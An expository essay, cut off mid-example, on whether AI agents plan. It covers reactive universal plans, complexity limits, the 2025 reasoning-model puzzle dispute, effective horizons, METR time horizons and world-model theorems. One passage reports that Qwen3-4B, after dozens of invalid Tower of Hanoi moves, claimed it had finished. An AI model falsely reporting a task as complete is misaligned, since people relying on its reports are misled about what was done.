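Marcel Schoppers introduced universal plans for robots in unpredictable surroundings. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. A fixed sequence of actions would soon fail, so Schoppers wanted the robot to have a response ready for any arrangement of the blocks. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes this as trading space for time, because the robot stores more so that it can respond faster.

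Matthew Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that a table of reactions would take up far too much space. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, and a literal table needs an entry for each. Ginsberg used a counting argument to show that an electronic circuit usually can't produce the same answers with fewer parts.

Suppose the robot only has to decide whether to act. It has two choices in each of the 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different plans. A circuit is made of gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any gate or sensor, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits with g gates. Unless g is very large, there aren't enough circuits for all the plans. A typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30.

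Ginsberg's first example was stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. The second was a winning combination in chess. A human player can work out the main line and deal with surprises if they arise, but a universal plan must contain a response to every move the opponent could make, including the bad ones.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument concerns arbitrary functions, but real tasks have structure that a small system can exploit.

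Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of labelled blocks. He ran it on a problem with 45 blocks. These can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and a visual system supplies a few movable markers that point at places in the scene. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same label. If there are blocks on top of that one, Blockhead moves them onto the table one at a time. Then it puts the matching block in place, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process.

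Blockhead has no world model and never predicts what an arrangement will lead to. It doesn't represent most of the scene, because it moves all the blocks in the way onto the table, regardless of which blocks they are. It keeps some memory in the positions of its markers, so the same scene can lead to different actions at different times.

The figure of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which Chapman simplified by giving it direct access to the simulated blocks. Ginsberg had already warned that a plan can look small because specially designed sensors do the computing. Chapman replies that his markers are general-purpose tools and that, apart from reading letters, human vision seems to have similar ones. His example is convincing for this task, and it shows that a system can succeed across an astronomical number of situations without a huge table or planning.

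*Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) makes a similar point by comparing the number of states in a world of N blocks, about Nᴺ, with the size of actual universal plans for it, which grows only in proportion to N³. Doubling the number of blocks from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of states by about 10¹⁶ but the size of the plan by only 8. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if some block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" covers every possible x, whereas a table would need separate entries.

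There is a general reason to expect such savings. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson explain in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that a reactive plan represents a set of ordinary plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal. Many of these plans share long segments, so engineers often write the set compactly as an algorithm.

Ginsberg didn't deny that some plans are compact. He recognised that his argument seemed to apply to planning as well, because a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do, and that programs might do the same in a predictable world. But Chapman noted that predictability could equally help a universal plan. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) directs his objection at "pure" reactive plans, which cover all situations. He separates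 these from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

### Small, fast and complete

Counting shows that most possible plans are large, but the plans people care about are not typical, so counting alone doesn't settle whether those plans can be compact. In 1996, Jonsson and Backstrom proved that no compact plan can handle a certain realistic kind of problem, assuming a widely held conjecture about computation.

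They call a universal plan complete if it reaches the goal from every state from which the goal is reachable. A plan is small if its size and working memory grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. It is fast if it takes at most polynomial time to choose each action. Polynomial growth is eventually much slower than exponential growth. For n = 50, n³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

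It is easy to design a system that handles every state if the system can be either very large or very slow. A full table is fast when stored as a tree of yes-or-no questions. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, 100 questions lead to the right entry, but the tree may have about 10³⁰ entries. A planner that starts a new search in every state is small but may be extremely slow.

The planner must also look for a *shortest* route each time. Suppose the goal is to turn on a lamp, and there is an irrelevant switch nearby. Whether the switch is on or off, a planner that ignores the length of the route might plan to flip it and then turn on the lamp. That plan works if carried out in full, but an agent that carries out only the first step before planning again will keep flipping the switch and never turn on the lamp.

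It is harder to determine whether a universal plan can be small, fast and complete at once. Jonsson and Backstrom report a partial answer that Bart Selman obtained in 1994. Unless the same conjecture is false, some goals even in the blocks world have no small and fast universal plan that always finds the fewest moves. Blockhead is consistent with this result because it copies stacks without trying to minimize moves.

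Jonsson and Backstrom proved that in some problems such a plan can't even be sure of reaching the goal. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem:

1. The puzzle, called 3SAT, has n variables that can each be true or false. It also has a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. It is easy to check a proposed setting, but there are 2ⁿ settings to try.
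2. In the planning version, one kind of action sets a variable to true or false, and the agent can't change it afterwards. Another kind ticks off a clause once the settings satisfy it. There are (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses, and the goal is to have all of them ticked.
3. The clauses that don't appear in a particular puzzle are already ticked at the start. Every puzzle with n variables therefore has the same actions and the same goal, and only the starting state differs. A single universal plan has to deal with all of them.
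4. Each action makes one new fact true, and no action reverses it. A run therefore lasts at most 8n³ + 2n steps, or 8,020 steps for 10 variables.
5. If a universal plan were small, fast and complete, anyone could solve a puzzle by following the plan from the puzzle's starting state. It would reach the goal exactly when a satisfying setting exists. The number of steps is polynomial and each step is fast, so the whole process would be fast too.
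6. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that if small, fast procedures of this sort existed for 3SAT, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels. A first-level problem is to decide whether something exists, such as a setting that satisfies all the clauses of a formula. A second-level problem might be to decide whether some move works against every reply, and each further level adds another alternation between "some" and "every". If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, no problem in it would be harder than the problems at that level. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that this doesn't happen, and if they are right, no universal plan can be small, fast and complete for all these problems.

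The planning problem in this proof is a severe test of foresight. At the start, the agent can set any variable either way, with no immediate sign that a choice is wrong. But a wrong choice can make the goal permanently unreachable, so a complete plan must get these choices right the first time.

The theorem also applies whether a programmer wrote the plan's rules or a neural network learned them over a very long training run, because the procedures in Karp and Lipton's result may use any information that depends only on n, even information that no computer could calculate. Jonsson and Backstrom add that the theorem still holds for plans that use Schoppers's variables, although these variables do shrink plans for many other problems.

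Choosing actions at random partly avoids this problem. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, study problems in which the agent can always undo its last action. There, a plan that chooses at random is small, picks each action quickly, and will very probably reach the goal if the goal is reachable. But it may need an enormous number of steps. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the world, their most pessimistic bound on the average number of steps is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

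| Way of choosing actions | Size | Time per action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of best actions | Can be exponential | Short | Complete |
| Shortest-route planner run in every state | Small | Can be exponential | Complete |
| Random actions | Small | Short | Very probable where actions are reversible, but perhaps after exponentially many steps |
| Compact rules such as Blockhead's | Small | Short | Depends on the structure of the task |

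### What success under limits shows

These results suggest how to design a test that a table can't pass. Suppose the puzzles in a family differ in 100 independent yes-or-no features, so that there are about 10³⁰ of them. The examiner draws puzzles at random after the developers have finished building the agent. If the agent has 10¹³ bits of storage, a little over a terabyte, it can hold separate answers to at most about one puzzle in 10¹⁷. If it guesses among four possible answers to each of the rest, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is about 1 in 10¹². An agent that does so is almost certainly computing its answers from the features of each puzzle.

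The puzzles must be fresh, or the developers may have stored the answers to the ones in the test. The agent must not be able to draw on unlimited outside storage, because the calculation would no longer apply. The examiner should also limit the number of actions and the total time, or an agent might succeed by wandering at random.

Blockhead's 152 gates could solve a million new block-stacking problems, because the same few rules work for all of them. But if a test includes many kinds of problem with different structures, an agent that relies on compact rules needs a suitable rule for each kind. At some point, a general method for searching through the consequences of actions may take up less room than all those rules.

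Success on many fresh and varied problems under such limits is therefore good evidence that an agent computes when it chooses. It is weaker evidence of planning, because Blockhead also computes when it chooses. It moves its markers and checks what they point at, but it doesn't compare possible futures. The evidence for planning is stronger if the problems have no known shortcut, especially if early mistakes can't be undone. Even then, the agent may have found a shortcut that the examiner missed.

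Block raises a different worry about any condition on size. A computer could in principle simulate a person by calculating how every particle in that person's body moves. The simulation would not need an exponentially large table, yet Block doubts that it would be intelligent. It is less of a problem for a test of planning, because if the person compares several routes before choosing one, the simulation must reproduce the steps of that comparison before it produces the choice.

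### Worst cases and single passes

The theorems concern worst cases. A plan is incomplete if it fails in a single solvable state, however rare. A test samples the cases that its designers consider likely or interesting, and many of these may be easy. For example, if a 3SAT puzzle has 100 variables but only ten clauses, none of which share a variable, a random setting satisfies all ten about a quarter of the time. If 99% of the puzzles in a test are easy and 1% are hard, an agent with shallow rules can score 99%.

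The theorems imply that no single polynomial limit can hold as problems grow, but they don't give the size at which a compact plan will first fail. A real test uses problems of particular sizes, perhaps 20 blocks or 50 variables, and a large enough agent may handle all of those by reacting.

A small, fast universal plan can still involve planning. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that if an algorithm can find shortest solutions to a problem in polynomial time, then the problem has a small and fast universal plan. One such plan runs the algorithm in every state, so it is itself a fast planner.

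This matters for deep neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of simple units. A single pass through such a network, as in Labiosa and Hanna's reactive policy, could include some planning, even though it is natural to contrast the two. A pass through 50 layers is 50 rounds of computation, one after another. Ginsberg's remark about gates applies here too. Some layers could predict what each option would lead to, and later ones could compare the results. The number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, but a short search is still possible. Another network of the same size might have learned only the results of such searches, and the two networks could choose the same action in every situation.

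## Task length and the lookahead a task requires

Making a task longer doesn't always rule out shallow methods. An agent that only reacts might get through ten steps by luck or habit, and even a thousand steps in the right order, which look like the work of a planner, can sometimes be completed without planning. The Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle that AI researchers still use, is one example.

The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs on the first and the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. All the other discs have to move to the middle peg before the largest can move, and then move again onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs.

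A simple rule gives all these moves. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disc to the next peg, always going round the pegs in the same direction, which depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. An agent that follows the rule only has to remember whether its last move was odd or even, and it never considers where a move will lead. It could also work out the moves in any order. Move 640, for example, shifts the eighth-smallest disc, because 640 can be halved seven times before it becomes odd.

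A chess problem can be short but hard. If White can force checkmate in five moves, the game is over within nine half-moves, but with about 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 80 trillion sequences of that length. The right first move may give away the queen, and a player who doesn't know the pattern has to follow the replies almost to the end to see why it works. Good programs skip most of the sequences but still have to search deeply. A master who has seen the pattern may play the same move without searching at all.

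*Task length* is the number of steps a task takes, or the time a skilled person needs for it. *Required lookahead* is the number of steps ahead an agent must search to find the right next action, given the estimates it already has. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, but its required lookahead is zero for an agent that knows the rule for choosing each move.

### The puzzle experiments of 2025

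This distinction was central to a public dispute in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models attempted four puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, with 25 attempts per size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero, and near that size the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at about eight discs, or 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

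When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same problem size. They found this surprising, because following a procedure should be easier than inventing one. If supplying the plan doesn't help, the lack of a plan probably wasn't the main obstacle.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model had to solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to move the fifth disc on move 23, although the smallest disc moves on every odd-numbered turn in the shortest solution. After about 40 more invalid moves, its output ended with a claim that it had finished. *BeyondBench* classes this as a failure to keep track of the state.

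Length was also a poor guide to which puzzles the models could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training, and they warn against ranking different puzzles by complexity.

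*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, criticized the experiment itself. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't carry six or more pairs across under these rules. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

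A model can fail to list 32,767 moves and still know how to produce them, as asking it for a program shows. But writing the program doesn't show that the model planned, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that it could have remembered. So success and failure on this puzzle are both weak evidence about foresight.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked both parts of the dispute with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still struggled with about eight discs or more, so long answers weren't the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four discs. They mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing, like the replanning agent in the previous section that keeps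 flipping an irrelevant switch.

Their results on River Crossing show that a longer task can be easier than a shorter one, even within the same puzzle. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but it often failed with only four or five pairs when the boat held three. With a boat for four, there is an easy routine in which two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and so on until everyone is across. This never separates anyone from their agent, and it takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. A boat for three is too small for this routine, and few sequences of moves then lead to a solution.

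### The effective horizon

The puzzles show that a task's length can differ from the lookahead it requires, but they don't provide a way to measure lookahead. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed a measure in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They assume the agent starts with very poor estimates, judging each position by the average reward it would collect if it acted at random from there.

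Their algorithm is called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, and it works as follows:

1. At the first time step, go through every possible sequence of k actions.
2. Play each sequence, act at random until the end of the run, and record the total reward. Do this m times and take the average.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Move on to the next time step, replay the actions kept so far, and repeat.

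If there are A actions to choose from and a run lasts T steps, GORP needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. This equals T² × A^H, where

H = k + log_A m.

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It rises when the agent has to search more steps ahead or needs more random runs to tell good actions from bad ones.

A task can have a short effective horizon even if its reward comes late. Suppose an agent makes 50 choices between two actions. It earns a point for each correct action before its first mistake, and it receives all its points at the end. If the first action is correct and the rest are random, the agent earns just under 2 points on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). If the first action is wrong, it earns nothing. A few random runs from each first action are enough to show which is better, even though the points arrive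 only after the last choice.

Now suppose the agent's only reward is a single point for getting all 50 actions correct. After a correct first action, random play succeeds about once in 2⁴⁹ runs. The correct first action still has the higher average score, but no one could run enough trials to detect the difference. The effective horizon is now about 50, the full length of the task.

In any puzzle without chance or opponents that gives a fixed reward for reaching the goal in time, an action has a random-play average above zero exactly when the goal can still be reached in time after it. An agent that had the exact averages could therefore solve even the 3SAT planning problems from the previous section by comparing its immediate options. Obtaining the averages is the only hard part, so H has to count random runs as well as steps of search.

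Comparing immediate options can fail when rewards differ in size. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another opens a door to 20 further actions, one of which gives a reward of 10 and the others nothing. Choosing randomly among those 20 earns 0.5 on average, so an agent that values the door by that average takes the reward of 1. An agent that searches two steps ahead finds the reward of 10.

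Laidlaw and colleagues then checked how often real benchmarks need this kind of search. They collected 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the generated games in Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some of the games so they could list every state and calculate the exact averages. In 104 environments, an agent can act optimally by picking the action that would be best if all later moves were random. They also trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on each environment for up to five million steps.

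| Is the action that looks best under random later moves always optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. In the 15 exceptions, a few steps of lookahead on the random-play averages were enough.

The effective horizon also predicted difficulty much better than length did. The rank correlation with how much experience PPO needed was 0.81 for a formula based on the effective horizon and 0.24 for a worst-case formula based on the full length. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula puts the experience needed at up to about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

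In those 104 environments, then, an agent can play perfectly by looking up one stored number for each action, so a perfect score isn't evidence of planning. Because the environments are deterministic, the agent could also repeat a memorized list of actions. These results don't show how PPO's networks choose their actions, and some of the networks might look ahead.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, changed the same 155 environments so that an agent could no longer play from a fixed list of actions. At each step, there was a 25% chance that the previous action would be repeated. In more than half of the environments, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best possible result by comparing random-play averages, and in many more, searching two to five steps ahead was enough. They also built a learning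 algorithm, SQIRL, that explores only by acting at random and then looks a few steps ahead. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the cases where PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, both did, but in none of the cases where both failed.

Later work has used the idea to train agents from random data. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) includes a proof that, in a row of five cells with a single goal, the value of a cell under random moves never rises as one moves away from the goal. An agent that always steps towards the higher value therefore reaches the goal, even though the data came from an agent moving at random.

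The effective horizon describes a task for an agent that knows only how random play turns out. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs and a limit of 1,023 moves, random play almost never finishes, and the effective horizon is close to 1,023. The simple rule still solves the puzzle without search. A long effective horizon therefore doesn't show that a successful agent planned, although a short one does show that the task requires little planning. The measure also leaves out what an agent can carry over from similar situations, and calculating it requires a complete list of states, which nobody can write for a software project.

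### Length in human time

Researchers usually measure the length of such tasks by the time a person needs to complete them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known version of this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

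According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. It then has a model try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula, which one can write as

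p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls with length. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance at a two-hour task and a 33% chance at a four-hour task. The horizon measures the task and not the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures for November 2026. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023.

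The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimated how difficulty varied with task length, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The kind of work matters too. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring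 training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

METR excludes some work that is long only because it has many separate parts. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By this standard the Tower of Hanoi isn't long either, since anyone can work out move 640 without working out the others. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

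That kind of task needs memory and can't be split up, but it may still need little foresight. An agent that reads each error message, makes the usual repair and runs the program again is responding to one situation after another, and it could do so for many hours.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025) offered a simple explanation for why models fail at longer tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. He found that this model fitted METR's 2025 data well.

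If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.999, that chance is about 90%, and the agent's 50% horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing, rises from about 69 to 693. An agent can therefore get a horizon ten times as long by making a tenth as many mistakes, without looking any further ahead.

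Correcting mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. It completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, as does an agent that makes errors in only 0.1% of its steps and repairs none.

Ord's model also implies that an agent is reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon should be about a third as long, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of just under 9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about METR's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, without relying on Ord's model. He argues that we can't infer anything about reliable performance from success half the time.

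The model can't be right about individual tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed at another third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every such task and tried each one six times, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of them. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for GPT-5.

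OpenAI's figures don't fit a constant failure rate either. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, because the model would have to get through the original length twice without failing. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so they should have succeeded at about 21% of tasks that take four to eight hours, but they succeeded at 35%. The agents may have repaired many of their mistakes. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because the easy ones stay easy when they get longer.

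The data available so far aren't enough to settle the matter from the shape of the curve. When METR compared ways to fit one agent's results, several predicted held-out results about equally well, including a survival curve that allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task.

### Supplying the plan

A more direct approach is to remove planning from the task and see whether agents still differ in how long a task they can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they told the model which words to look up, and the model had to add those words' numbers to a running total. The model was given the knowledge and the plan it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps.

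Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. So models can differ widely in the length of task they complete even when the task requires no planning.

The error rate also rose as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more new mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. This also departs from Ord's constant rate, since one error makes the next more likely. Better reasoning can therefore lengthen a run by keeping the agent from copying its own mistakes, whether or not the agent compares possible futures.

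### Planning, or reliability and repair

The rise in time horizons could still reflect better planning. A large software project involves early decisions about how to divide up the program or store its data, and a bad choice may cause trouble only hours later. An agent that couldn't make such choices well would presumably fail at many 27-hour tasks, however carefully it wrote each line. A theorem in the next section connects success at sufficiently deep goals with having a world model.

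But in METR's tasks, an agent can usually make a mistake, see that a test fails and try something else. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, where METR says that very few of them are "punishing". Marcus adds that the graph doesn't show what caused the gains. He suspects that much of the recent progress comes from code interpreters, verification tools and the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

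Progress seems weaker where an agent can't check its work as it goes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. This would fit with long horizons depending heavily on feedback, but designing a good test also takes judgment and originality, so poor foresight may not be the reason.

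Long horizons also seem to depend on written reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) had models answer more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without writing out any reasoning. Under this condition, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of just over 3 minutes. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so this figure isn't directly comparable to METR's. But if a model needs written steps to get much further, it matters whether those steps compare the consequences of several options or only record the last result and name the next thing to do.

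I think the evidence favours reliability and repair as the larger part of the explanation, mainly because both can lengthen a horizon so much without any change in foresight. It is indirect evidence, however, and Sinha and colleagues studied a task much simpler than software engineering. Four kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

- **Runs with an expert's plan.** METR could give an agent a good plan for half of its attempts at each long task. If the agent then did much better, planning had been holding it back. If it did no better, as in the Tower of Hanoi, the trouble was in carrying the plan out.
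- **Restarts from saved points.** An examiner could save a run every half hour and let the agent continue many times from each point. A slip in execution would show up as a drop in the success rate at the moment it happened. A bad early decision would lower the success rate long before any test failed.
- **Runs without repair.** If the examiner hid the test results or made actions irreversible, an agent that relied on trial and error would lose most of its horizon. One that worked out consequences beforehand should lose less.
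- **Tasks of equal length but different lookahead.** River Crossing already provides a small example. A larger set could hold the number of steps fixed and vary how far ahead the agent must search to choose correctly, including tasks with tempting wrong first moves.

The restarts would probably be the most informative, because they show which decisions success depended on. They also leave the task unchanged, though they require many more runs. But an agent that makes those decisions well may still be relying on habits it learned from other projects.

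## What success at long goals reveals about an agent's knowledge

An agent seems to need some knowledge of how its surroundings behave to make good decisions throughout a long task, whether it plans or relies on habits. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025. They showed that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of long goals, an examiner can work out from its choices alone roughly how likely each action is to lead to each result. Testing whether an agent achieves such goals therefore also tests what it knows. Whether it also tests for planning depends on how an agent could have come to make those choices.

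### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. The agent sees the whole state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This last assumption excludes two cases where looking ahead matters a great deal. In the maze from the first section, taking the reward of 1 shuts the door for the rest of the run. In the planning problems built from logic puzzles, one wrong setting can put the goal out of reach.

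A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in those states, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

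The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this bound for every goal up to some maximum depth, and that it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

### How a first move reveals a probability

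Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a drawer with probability 0.7, and an examiner wants to know whether the robot's behaviour reflects that probability. The examiner asks the robot to raise one arm and then press the button 25 times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the drawer opens at most 12 times, or if it raises its right arm and the drawer opens more than 12 times.

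Raising an arm commits the robot to one of the alternatives before the first press and has no effect on the drawer. With a probability of 0.7, more than 12 openings is by far the more likely alternative, so a competent robot raises its right arm. The examiner then repeats the question with other thresholds.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
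|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 98% | Right arm |
| 16 | 32% | 68% | Right arm |
| 17 | 49% | 51% | Right arm |
| 18 | 66% | 34% | Left arm |

A perfect agent first raises its left arm at a threshold of 18. The examiner subtracts a half, divides by the 25 presses and gets an estimate of 0.70. An agent with δ = 0.1 might switch at 17, because 49% is more than nine tenths of 51%, but it can't switch at 16 or wait until 19. Its estimate is therefore either 0.66 or 0.70.

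Trying every threshold takes at most 25 questions, and halving the range each time takes about five. The examiner repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, and so recovers all the transition probabilities, which make up a world model, without looking inside the agent.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Each press counts as two sub-goals, one for getting to the button and pressing it and one for the result. With the first move, 25 presses make a goal of depth 51. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

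√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.5. At depth 51, the bottom is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. At depth 501, it is at most about 0.033, so making the goals about ten times as deep cuts the maximum error to about a third. The bound is loose, since for the drawer it allows an error of almost 0.1 when the estimate can't be off by more than 0.04.

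Even a poor agent can reveal a lot about its knowledge if the goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, an agent may achieve goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet at depth 501 the error for P = 0.5 is at most 0.1.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the drawer opens once in a hundred presses, the maximum error at depth 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability of the drawer opening. An agent can satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still know almost nothing about results this unlikely.

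### Goals that end after one step

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability.

If either of two buttons might open the drawer, an agent that wants it open at the next step presses the better one. Its choice shows which button it treats as better, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. An agent needs only a ranking of its actions to do well at such goals. In the proof, every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal and the shared probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Deeper goals reveal more because they test one action's results against a threshold that the examiner can move.

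An agent that passes only one-step tests may still have an excellent world model. The theorem shows that it doesn't need one to pass.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried this kind of questioning on simulated agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length.

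The questions were simpler than those in the proof. In each, the agent chose between aiming for a run of successes and aiming for a run of failures. If the drawer opens with probability 0.8, for example, ten successes in a row (probability 0.107) are less likely than one failure (0.2) but more likely than two in a row (0.04). The agent therefore switches to the run of successes when the alternative rises from one failure to two. The examiner takes the midpoint, 1.5, and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5, which gives an estimate for P of about 0.79.

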